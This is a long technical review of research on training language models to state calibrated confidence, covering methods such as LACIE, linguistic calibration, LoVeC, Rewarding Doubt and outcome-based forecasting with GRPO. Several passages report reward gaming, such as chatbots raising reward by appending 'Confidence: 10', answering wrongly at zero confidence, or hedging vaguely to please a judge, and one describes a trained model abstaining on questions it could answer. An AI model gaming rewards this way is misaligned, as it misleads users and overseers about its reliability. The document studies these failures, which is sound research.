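2. A fine-tuned copy of the chatbot rewrites the answer in a requested tone. The request is a control token, a special symbol in the input that stands for admitted ignorance, low confidence or high confidence.
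3. If the predicted chance is above 37.5%, the system requests high confidence. Otherwise it requests low confidence.

The first version often changed BlenderBot's answers along with their tone. Only 57% of its correct answers stayed correct after a request for high confidence. The researchers raised this to 88% by giving the rewriting model the original answer and a second control token for keeping the content the same.

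BlenderBot answered only 4.8% of trivia questions correctly, but it sounded confident in more than a quarter of its answers. Human judges found that 13.7% of these confident answers were right. When the predictor controlled how confident BlenderBot sounded, 38.9% of its confident answers were right, and overall accuracy hardly changed (5.1%).

The improvement came from cutting confident answers from 1,062 to 72 on the 3,793 test questions. About 28 of the 72 were right, whereas the original chatbot had given about 145 right answers confidently. The new system thus hedged most of its right answers too, and most of its confident answers were still wrong. For a chatbot that knows so little, hedging this often may be the best available policy. Even requesting low confidence every time raised accuracy to 22.2% among the few answers that judges still found confident.

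Three judges labeled each of 2,000 answers. All three agreed on whether the answer was right 94% of the time, but on how confident it sounded only 44% of the time. Many answers began with something like "I don't know, but", which one judge can take as an admission of ignorance and another as a cautious answer.

### Answers that a listener rightly accepts

Words like "probably" are only some of the cues that readers use. An authoritative tone, extra detail or an invented memory of seeing a film in the theater can make an answer convincing without any statement of confidence. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained on all these cues at once by letting a second language model decide whether an answer was convincing:

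1. A speaker model, Mistral-7B, writes ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions, with instructions to express its confidence.
2. A program compares each answer with the known one.
3. A listener model, also Mistral-7B, reads the question and the response and gives a probability of accepting it. The researchers blank out the answer itself, because the listener did not manage to ignore what it knew when they only told it to.
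4. A response counts as accepted if this probability is above the median for the training data, 0.66.
5. The responses to each question are compared in pairs. The best outcomes, equally good, are a right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that it rejects. A rejected right answer is worse, and an accepted wrong answer is worst.
6. The speaker trains on about 14,000 such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in a pair more probable relative to the other.

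This scheme has only two levels of confidence, so the model learns a cut-off. LACIE uses only the order of the four outcomes in step 5, but suppose they were worth 1, 1, 0 and −1. An answer with probability p of being right would then score 2p − 1 on average if it sounded convincing and 1 − p if it did not. Sounding convincing would score higher whenever p was above 2/3, so the model would be trained to use the same tone for an answer with a 70% chance of being right as for one with a 95% chance.

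The researchers compared LACIE with a model trained to prefer right answers to wrong ones, with no listener. The AUROC here measures how well the listener's probability of acceptance separates right answers from wrong ones:

| Speaker | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, no listener | AUROC, LACIE | Abstentions, untrained | Abstentions, LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.8% | 25.3% |
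| Llama3-8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 13.2% | 35.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 12.9% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-7B chat | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 13.8% | 29.4% |
| Llama3-8B chat | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Llama3-70B chat | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 2.3% | 4.6% |

The listener made a large difference for every speaker except the chat version of Llama3-8B. But the same Mistral-7B model judged both the training and the test answers, so part of the gain could come from fitting that model better.

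A test with people is more convincing, though small. Five crowdworkers accepted or rejected answers to 100 trivia questions, and the researchers dropped questions whose answers the workers already knew. From Mistral-7B without LACIE training, the workers accepted 31 right answers and 32 wrong ones, and rejected 6 right ones. From the LACIE model, they accepted 30 right answers and 17 wrong ones, and rejected 7 right ones. Training roughly halved the number of wrong answers that people accepted and barely changed the number of right ones, but more than a third of the answers they accepted from the LACIE model were still wrong.

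No training example contained an abstention, yet all six speakers learned to abstain more. The abstentions were not random, since the untrained model was less accurate on the questions where the trained model abstained. But the trained model also abstained on some questions that the untrained model answered correctly. When asked for a number one single from Diana Ross's album *Diana*, the untrained model correctly named "Upside Down", while the LACIE model replied that it wasn't familiar with her work. On TruthfulQA, which was not used in training, the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, and the share of informative ones fell from 99% to 90%.

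In 2026, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* found that refusing some questions did not make an AI system's definite answers seem any more confident to participants. The benefit of abstaining seems to be that people see fewer errors.

### Scoring the reader's forecast

Band and colleagues replaced acceptance and rejection with probabilities. In their setup, someone asks a model for a paragraph on a topic and later uses it to forecast the answer to a related question, giving each possible answer a probability. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. This definition applies whether the paragraph contains percentages, hedges or a list of alternatives.

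Let q be the request, z the paragraph, x the later question and y its true answer. The reader's forecast after reading is f(x, z), and f(x, z)ᵧ is the probability it gives to the true answer. The reward is the log score of that forecast, written so that higher is better:

R = ln f(x, z)ᵧ.

Llama 2 7B, the model being trained, writes almost no confidence statements of its own, so reinforcement learning would have few to reward. A first stage, called summary distillation, supplies them. Llama writes eight paragraphs for each request. Claude 2, a larger model from Anthropic, condenses these into one paragraph and gives each claim a confidence based on how often it appears. If six of the eight paragraphs name the same book, the summary might give that book a 75% chance. Llama then learns to write such summaries directly, through supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 requests.

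In the second stage, reinforcement learning maximizes the average of

ln f(x, z)ᵧ − β ln [π(z | q) / π₀(z | q)],

where π(z | q) is the probability that the model in training gives to the paragraph, π₀(z | q) is the probability from the model after the first stage, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from it. Asking Claude for a forecast on every paragraph would have been too expensive. The researchers therefore trained two smaller models to imitate Claude's forecasts, one that lists the answers a paragraph offers and one that gives each a probability. Since the second model scores each answer separately, its probabilities need not sum to 1, and a paragraph could earn a high reward by making every candidate look likely. A further penalty on the distance between the sum and 1 removes this loophole.

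For example, when asked to write about what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, besides the muffler for cars, the trained model gave a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. The silencer is right, so the reward would be ln 0.25 = −1.39. A comparison model, trained only to be factual, wrote without any hedge that he had invented the Maxim machine gun. A reader who believed it would give the silencer a probability of zero. The reward would then be minus infinity, but the researchers clip the probability at 0.0001, which makes the reward −9.21.

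Now suppose that 50%, 25% and 25% are the true chances, given what the model knows. The rewards for different statements would be:

| Chances stated for the three answers | Reward if the first is right | Reward if the second or third is right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | −0.69 | −1.39 | −1.04 |
| One third each | −1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | −0.22 | −2.30 | −1.26 |
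| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | −9.21 | −4.61 |

The honest paragraph has the highest average score. Knowledge also raises the score, since a model that can put 90% on the true answer scores −0.11. The model can't gain by offering an answer it knows is wrong and calling it doubtful, because the score depends only on the probability of the true answer.

Training used trivia questions only. In the results below, the factual model also trained with reinforcement learning, on the same questions, but with a reward for correctness alone. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE:

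| Test | Reader | Factual model | After summary distillation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | Claude 2 | 63.3%, 0.37 | 61.0%, 0.17 | 64.7%, 0.11 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | People | 59.6%, 0.40 | 57.4%, 0.16 | 60.1%, 0.12 |
| Jeopardy questions | Claude 2 | 64.1%, 0.36 | 62.5%, 0.16 | 65.7%, 0.09 |
| School and college science (SciQ) | Claude 2 | 56.1%, 0.44 | 54.9%, 0.31 | 56.9%, 0.21 |
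| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | Claude 2 | 38.0%, 0.62 | 38.5%, 0.39 | 38.9%, 0.34 |
| Claims in biographies | Claude 2 | 39.9%, 0.60 | 44.5%, 0.30 | 46.8%, 0.27 |

The factual model expresses no confidence, and the simulated evaluation counts its answers as 100% confident, so its ECE equals its error rate and is easy to beat. The original Llama with eight of the Claude summaries in its prompt is a stronger baseline, with an ECE of 0.26 on TriviaQA, 0.32 on SciQ and 0.48 on BioASQ. Both training stages improved on these figures, and neither reduced accuracy much.

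Calibration carried over well to Jeopardy questions, which resemble the training questions, but the ECE was three times as high on biomedical questions as on trivia. The researchers offer a less flattering explanation for the gain in accuracy over the factual model in the biographies: the hedging models made vaguer claims, which are more often true. In its biography of Rory Byrne, a racing car designer, the trained model expressed certainty only about his "profound impact on the development of Formula 1 cars".

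### A number after every sentence

The trained Llama usually put numbers on the claims that mattered for the test question. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) went further in *LoVeC*. Their models leave the wording of long answers unhedged and write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. The answers are no longer natural prose, but a program can read the scores, and readers don't have to interpret phrases like "I believe".

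A language model with access to web pages or Wikipedia first checks each sentence and gives it a factuality score, which the researchers rescale to a value f between 0 and 1. If c is the stated confidence on the same scale, the core of the reward is

f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c),

averaged over the sentences. This is the log score with a graded outcome, and it is highest at c = f. For a sentence with a factuality of 0.8, a confidence of 0.8 earns −0.50 and a confidence of 0.5 earns −0.69. The researchers trained one version with GRPO on this reward. A second version used DPO on pairs of identical texts, one with the fact-checker's scores after the sentences and one with random wrong scores.

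In the comparison below, Llama-3-8B added confidence statements to fixed texts, so no method could score better by writing safer sentences. LUQ, an existing method, samples several long answers and measures how well they agree. Each cell gives ECE, then the rank correlation between confidence and factuality, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no correlation. Training used only the first dataset.

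| Method | WildHallu (topics from user chats) | Biographies | PopQA (people, cities, films) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.06, 0.09 | 0.24, 0.01 | 0.24, 0.05 |
| LUQ | 0.22, 0.57 | 0.30, 0.64 | 0.23, 0.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.15, 0.51 | 0.26, 0.56 | 0.26, 0.53 |
| GRPO | 0.03, 0.57 | 0.04, 0.65 | 0.06, 0.63 |
| DPO | 0.05, 0.60 | 0.07, 0.66 | 0.02, 0.63 |

LoVeC's gain over LUQ is mostly in calibration. Its ranking is about as good as LUQ's, but it needs only one pass and took a twentieth of the time. The untrained model's low ECE on WildHallu is of little use, because its confidence scores there hardly differed between true and false sentences.

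Zhang and colleagues also checked which number tokens were most probable after a correct sentence. With GRPO, they were 10, 9, 8, 7 and so on in order. With supervised fine-tuning, they were 10, 0, 1, 4 and 8. Supervised fine-tuning had not trained the model to treat 9 as close to 10, a weakness that ConfTuner's loss avoids. When the models wrote their own texts, length and factual accuracy stayed about the same as before training.

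### Hedges that match the model's own consistency

All the methods described so far require knowing which answers are right. Eikema and colleagues needed only the model and a list of questions, because they trained the model to hedge according to how consistent its answers were. They call hedges that reflect this consistency "faithful." For example, if a model is asked ten times who committed a crime and names one man five times and other people the other five, an unhedged "it was him" overstates the model's confidence, whether or not he did it.

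To make the training data, the model answers each of 5,654 questions ten times. For each answer, another model finds what share of the remaining nine do not contradict it. A table maps this share to a phrase, such as "likely" for 55–70% and "certain" for more than 90%, and a third model adds the phrase to the answer. Fine-tuning uses all ten answers, not just the most frequent one, so the model learns to hedge without learning to favor one answer.

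The measure of success is 1 minus the average gap between how certain an answer sounds and how consistent it is, with each level of consistency weighted equally. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. The 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo2, an open model, scored 0.52 on the training dataset before fine-tuning, 0.58 when a prompt asked it to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

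Faithful hedges can still mislead, because a model that repeats the same popular misconception ten times out of ten learns to introduce it with "It is certain that". Some hedges also read strangely. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was "unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". This was its answer, but most people would read it as a denial.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) criticize such fixed phrasing as repetitive and handle confidence and wording in separate steps. They first use reinforcement learning to train the model to give each sentence a confidence score. The reward depends mainly on whether the scores match the model's consistency, with smaller parts for accuracy and for calibration against the facts, which guard against confident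 misconceptions. A second language model then rewrites the answer with hedges that suit the scores, the topic and the audience, so a developer can change the style without retraining.

The new element in the reinforcement learning is a second self-assessment. After writing an answer, the model predicts what share F′ of its confidence numbers are faithful, and the trainer compares this with the measured share F. For answers with above-average faithfulness, it multiplies that part of the advantage by

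1 + [1 − (F′ − F)²].

If 80% of the numbers are faithful and the model predicts 80%, the factor is 2. If it predicts 30%, the factor is 1.75. Even a bad self-assessment therefore lowers this part of an answer's advantage by only an eighth, but the paper reports results up to 63% better than with standard reinforcement learning. It covers ten tasks in all, and training on one dataset carried over to others without loss of accuracy. Human judges preferred the hedges to those of the strongest rival method 96% of the time for naturalness, variety, helpfulness and fit to the context. This is good evidence about style, but it doesn't show that the judges would infer the right probabilities from the text.

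### Whether people read as the simulated readers do

People and Claude matched closely in the trivia results of Band and colleagues, but the way the researchers chose the people weakens this evidence. They first gave 117 crowdworkers one question with three paragraphs, selected to be unambiguous, and only 32 gave the expected readings. An hour-long test, also on unambiguous examples, reduced these to 15. During the main study, the researchers dropped five more because their judgments had come to agree poorly with Claude's, and deleted their labels. Some of the people excluded were surely careless, but because the study removed people for disagreeing with Claude, its simulated reader, it can't show that people in general agree with Claude.

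The ten remaining workers still read confidence differently from Claude. Their readings for the final model had a correlation of 0.63 with Claude's. On a small sample that several workers read, their readings had a correlation of 0.89 with one another, which suggests that the workers shared a way of reading that Claude did not.

Later work has tried to better measure the confidence that hedges convey. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) trains a small model to turn hedged sentences into numbers and checks it against the survey of 123 people that Tian and colleagues used, which covers only 18 phrases. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives each hedge a distribution of perceived confidence instead of a single value. This better reflects how people disagree about what a hedge means, but the ratings behind it come from three language models.

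A simulated judge can also reward hedging that carries no information. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trained a model to write image captions, reduced the reward for captions with too many words like "possibly" and "appears", because systematic hedging could otherwise get favorable judgments from the model that compared the captions. Longer captions can contain more of these words before the reduction applies, so an occasional honest hedge is not penalized.

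*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) examines how ordinary users understand confidence, using interviews with eight people, a survey of 1,000 and an experiment with 5,151. Some interviewees took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Eight people are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but a training objective that assumes a percentage means the chance of being right will not work for readers who interpret it differently.

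In the experiment, each participant saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Most also saw a confidence signal: a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a hedged sentence with sources. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The effect did not differ significantly between the four kinds of signal. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also found a small effect in a 2026 experiment on AI advice: people rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

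A simulated reader that takes 85% and 30% at face value would move much further. The comparison is not quite fair because participants could judge the answers for themselves, while Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they knew. People who see many answers may also learn how reliable a signal is, as the participants in Kapoor and colleagues' exam study apparently did.

Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer had been right. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among those who had seen high confidence and 0.41 points among those who had seen low confidence. A confident wrong answer reduced trust more than a hedged right one, which gives some support to LACIE's ranking of an accepted wrong answer as the worst outcome.

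## Rewarding the stated probability alone, 2024 to 2025

Unlike a hedge, a stated probability can be scored without a reader to interpret it. If a model answers a question and adds "70%", a program can grade the answer and use a proper scoring rule to score the 70% against that grade. Reinforcement learning can then use the score as its reward.

*SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined this idea with fine-tuning. The researchers sampled several chains of reasoning for each question and had a second language model summarize where the chains disagreed. They fine-tuned the model on confidence scores and these summaries, which were worded as the model's reasons for doubt. They then used reinforcement learning with a Brier-type reward to adjust the confidence. A model that also writes the answer can exploit this type of reward when it is used alone, because a deliberately wrong answer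 at zero confidence scores as well as a right one at full confidence.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence

Ordinary chat training pushes stated confidence upward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a network called a reward model learns to predict which of two replies people prefer, and the chatbot then trains to produce replies that the reward model rates highly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how stated confidence scores affect these ratings. They added a random confidence score from 0 to 10 to each reply in pairs where people had chosen one reply and rejected the other.

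When two copies of the same reply differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with 7 to 10 than to the copy with 0 to 3, even for replies that people had rejected. A chatbot can therefore raise its reward by writing "Confidence: 10" after any reply. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, two chat models used much of the scale before this kind of training and mostly stated scores near the top afterwards.

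The researchers tried two corrections, both using PPO (proximal policy optimization). This algorithm, which predates GRPO, trains an extra network to predict the reward and compares each response's actual reward with that prediction.

PPO-M retrains the reward model. Each chosen and each rejected reply appears once with high and once with low confidence, and the loss is

−ln σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − ln σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)),

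where R is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when high confidence raises the reward of a good reply and lowers that of a bad one.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the reply, obtains a reward r for the rest, and compares r with a running average m of past rewards. With the confidence s rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the chatbot receives

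r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5).

Suppose m is 0. A good reply with r = 1 gets 1.8 at 90% confidence and 0.2 at 10%. A bad reply with r = −1 gets −1.8 at 90% and −0.2 at 10%.

Neither correction needs a list of right answers, so a developer can apply either to ordinary chat data. But both reward agreement with a reward model's scores, which are only loosely related to correctness. PPO-C also has the same defect as absolute error. Its reward is linear in s, so a model maximizes its expected reward by stating 100% for any reply whose expected score is above average and 0% for any other.

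For Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, answering without written reasoning, the results were:

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before human-feedback training | 0.208 | 0.589 | 71.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 76.4% |
| Ordinary reward model, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.222 | 0.511 | 77.5% |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.557 | 77.1% |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.584 | 77.0% |

The third row is the best evidence that the reward model's bias does harm. Asking for confidence during training without changing the reward model raised ECE and left the confidence scores almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Both corrections lowered ECE considerably, but their AUROC was no better than ordinary PPO's. They mainly lowered confidence overall. On GSM8K, where the model got only about 10% of the word problems right without written reasoning, ECE was still 0.80 after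 PPO-C. The corrections did little harm elsewhere, and scores on a conversation test stayed close to ordinary PPO's.

### A clipped log score for an answer already given

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, replaced the reward model with a check against known answers. The model first answers a question. The training program then treats this answer as fixed text, and the model writes a whole number from 0 to 10 for its confidence. Let q be that number divided by 10. The reward is

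- ln q if the answer is right,
- ln(1 − q) if the answer is wrong,

with q limited to the range from 0.001 to 0.999. This is the log score with its sign reversed. The last two columns below give the average reward for answers with a 70% and a 96% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average at 70% | Average at 96% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.91 | −0.001 | −4.84 | −6.63 |
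| 2 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.19 | −1.55 |
| 5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 | −0.39 |
| 9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 | −0.19 |
| 10 | −0.001 | −6.91 | −2.07 | −0.28 |

The limit on q keeps the penalty for a wrong answer at 10 finite, though still three times as large as the penalty at 9. It also determines when a 10 is worth the risk. Comparing the last two rows, 10 has the higher average reward only if the answer's chance of being right is above about 98%. With a limit of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the chance would have to be above 99%. The Brier score would favor 10 from 95% upward, since it always favors the nearest available number. (For wrong answers, the formula printed in the paper caps 1 − q from above and would still produce the logarithm of zero. The paper's description in words gives the version used here.)

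The researchers rescale the reward to run from −1 to 1, which does not change the best confidence to state. A reply in the wrong format receives −3. Training changes only the confidence stated after a finished answer, so the model has no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

They trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA with PPO for seven days on one graphics processor, and compared it with several other methods:

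| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, same prompt | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Prompt for five guesses with probabilities | 0.161 | 0.667 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| LACIE, as reported by its own paper | 0.120 | 0.720 |
| PPO-M | 0.326 | 0.527 |
| PPO-C | 0.361 | 0.544 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 |

Accuracy was 63.1% both before and after training. Unlike PPO-M and PPO-C in this comparison, the log reward improved discrimination as well as calibration. After training, the model's single stated probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than ten samples did.

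The probe is the hardest baseline to beat. On TriviaQA, its ECE was lower than Rewarding Doubt's for all five models tested. With Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's ECE was 0.019 and Rewarding Doubt's was 0.148; with Gemma-2-9B, they were 0.030 and 0.092. Rewarding Doubt had the higher AUROC for every model except Gemma-2-9B, where the two were nearly equal. The comparison is slightly uneven because the probe's prompt asked for the answer alone and sometimes produced less accurate answers. The probe may well be enough if a program will read the confidence, but Rewarding Doubt has the advantage of putting the number in the text.

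Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested the model trained on TriviaQA on two datasets from other fields. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. The probe did worse, with an ECE of 0.210 and an AUROC of 0.55. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE worsened slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293. The model answered 71.6% of these questions correctly, so stating full confidence every time would have given an ECE of 0.284. The researchers put more weight on the AUROC, and the trained scores do rank answers better, but a user who read them as probabilities would have been no better off than before training.

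Questions in QAMPARI have many right answers, and the model lists its answers with a confidence for each. Training on single-answer trivia lowered ECE on QAMPARI from 0.532 to 0.178. Training on QAMPARI itself lowered it to about 0.1 (the paper gives both 0.082 and 0.106).

### Forecasts scored against events

When a model is asked whether Apple will launch a phone on a certain day, its only answer is a probability, so it can't improve its score by deliberately giving a wrong answer. However, the feedback is noisy because each event either happens or doesn't. A calibrated forecast of 70% has a Brier loss of 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 the other three times.

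In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date before the question closed and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned and then stated a probability p. The reward was −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A reply without a readable probability earned −1, the worst possible reward. They used each question only once, in chronological order, because a second pass would have taught the model what had happened.

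They compared GRPO with two alternatives. One was GRPO without the division by the group's standard deviation. The other, ReMax, subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward and also doesn't divide. Further runs added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles. The test used 1,265 Polymarket questions with forecast dates after the last training question had been settled:

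| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The 14-billion-parameter model, untrained | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1, a leading model of the time | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division, larger training set | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, larger training set, seven predictions combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained models overtook o1, a much larger model, although only the ReMax result was significantly better than o1's. Market prices were still more accurate than the trained models' forecasts, and the gap was larger than the whole gain from training. In a simulation that bet one share on each question, the ReMax forecasts earned $52 on stakes of $433, compared with $39 for o1. Nearly all of this profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, so the forecasts seem to have contained useful information where traders were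 undecided.

Standard GRPO produced overly extreme forecasts. In a run without extra safeguards, 39.3% were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance, the model wrote that the chance was "almost zero" and then gave a forecast of 0.000. Without the division, 7.9% of forecasts were extreme, but the model switched between English and Chinese and left sentences in fragments. Turtel and colleagues had to add penalties for gibberish and missing explanations. With these penalties and the larger training set, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme and gibberish was rarer.

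### How GRPO pushes forecasts to extremes

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) explained the extreme forecasts. All responses in a GRPO group forecast the same event, so they share one outcome, and the spread of their rewards depends on that outcome.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and four responses forecast 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The reward is the negative Brier score. The second and third columns below give each reward minus the group's average. The last two give the advantage averaged over both outcomes, first without and then with the division by the standard deviation:

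| Forecast | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average advantage, no division | Average advantage, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | **+0.015** | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | **+0.38** |
| Standard deviation | 0.057 | 0.168 | | |

Without the division, 70% has the highest average advantage, as it should under a proper scoring rule. With the division, 90% has the highest, and the average for 70% is slightly negative. All four forecasts are fairly high, so their rewards are close together when the event happens and far apart when it doesn't. Dividing by 0.057 multiplies the common small gains by nearly 18, while dividing by 0.168 multiplies the rare large losses by only 6, so a confident miss counts for about a third of what it should.

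In general, let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the rewards when the event happens and σ₀ the standard deviation when it doesn't. For large groups, Bereket and Leskovec show that GRPO weights the two cases by p/σ₁ and (1 − p)/σ₀ instead of p and 1 − p. The model is then trained toward the wrong probability:

p̃ = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

In the example, p̃ is 0.87.

The error feeds itself. Take forecasts that cluster tightly around a value m. Under Gneiting and Raftery's general formula for proper rules, a small change in the forecast q changes the reward by (1 − q)G″(q) per unit if the event happens and by −qG″(q) if it does not. The two standard deviations are therefore in the ratio (1 − m) to m, whichever smooth rule the trainer uses, and the formula for p̃ becomes

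p̃/(1 − p̃) = [p/(1 − p)] × [m/(1 − m)].

The model trains toward odds equal to the true odds multiplied by the odds it already states. If the true chance is 70% and the model starts by stating 70%, the target is 84%. Once it states 84%, the target is 93%, and after that 97%. Forecasts end up near 100% for any event with a true chance above one half and near 0% for any event below it. The log score penalizes confident misses heavily, but it does not prevent this, because the division cancels the penalty's larger scale. Bereket and Leskovec worked mainly with the log score, found the same pattern in advantages calculated for the Brier score, and suspected that it held for strictly proper scoring rules in general.

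They confirmed the effect in two experiments. The first used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own fixed chance of "yes", and a minimal model that only picked a number from 0.01 to 0.99. The second trained the language model Qwen3-4B on real biology questions about whether turning down a certain gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. Both used the log score as the reward. RLOO, one of the algorithms compared, subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group but does not divide by the standard deviation.

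| Algorithm | Artificial questions, ECE | Artificial questions, AUROC | Gene experiments, ECE | Gene experiments, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

With GRPO, the forecasts for the artificial questions all went to 0.01 or 0.99. Accuracy, which measures only whether a forecast is on the correct side of 0.5, was about the same for all four algorithms, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The damage in the gene experiment is somewhat greater than it would be in practice, because the researchers kept training with GRPO after its score on validation questions had begun to fall, to see where it would settle.

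Leaving out the division removes the effect. With G responses in a group, subtracting the group average gives (G − 1)/G of the true advantage in expectation. For four responses, this is three quarters of the true advantage for every forecast, so the steps are smaller but in the correct direction. PPO and RLOO don't divide, so they need no change.

The calculation assumes one outcome per group. When a model states confidence in its own answers, a group can contain both right and wrong answers, so the bias may take a different form. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) nevertheless omits the division when training answer confidence with a Brier reward, because dividing can turn small differences in reward into extreme updates.

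### Forecasting agents in 2026

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) extended the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. GRPO then trains toward probabilities proportional to each outcome's true probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome. This can make a forecast overconfident, but it can also flatten it or move probability from one outcome to another. Even with two outcomes, the odds formula gives a target of 50% when the true chance is 70% and the forecasts cluster around 30%.

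In their own training, the forecasts became too extreme. They ran GRPO with and without the division, under both the Brier and the log score, on GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. Whichever score they trained on, the division made both scores worse and barely changed accuracy. Most of the worsening in the Brier score came from miscalibration.

AlphaBet trains without the division and lets the model search a news archive before it forecasts. The model forecasts each event on several dates, each time searching only articles published by then. The training set had 1,028 events and 3,965 event-date pairs. On later events from the same source, training raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5% and lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. This is Brier's original version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model without this training, scored 0.624.

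Such a gain could come partly from finding better articles and partly from stating better probabilities. Ye and colleagues separated the two by saving the articles that each version of the model had found and having both versions forecast from the same set. When both used the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better, while switching a given forecaster to the trained model's articles improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Even without articles, the trained model scored 0.035 better, so more than half of its advantage in stating probabilities did not depend on reading news.

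Other groups have applied outcome rewards to larger models and more questions. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, by Thinking Machines and the forecasting company Mantic, reports that training on around 10,000 yes-or-no questions brought the open model gpt-oss-120b marginally ahead of the leading models in the comparison. *Future-as-Label* (2026), a follow-up by Turtel and others, also reports substantial gains in accuracy and calibration from training on resolved events. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains a model in real time. It generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's predictions, and updates the model when the events resolve. Outcomes can't leak into the training data because they don't exist yet when the model makes its forecasts.

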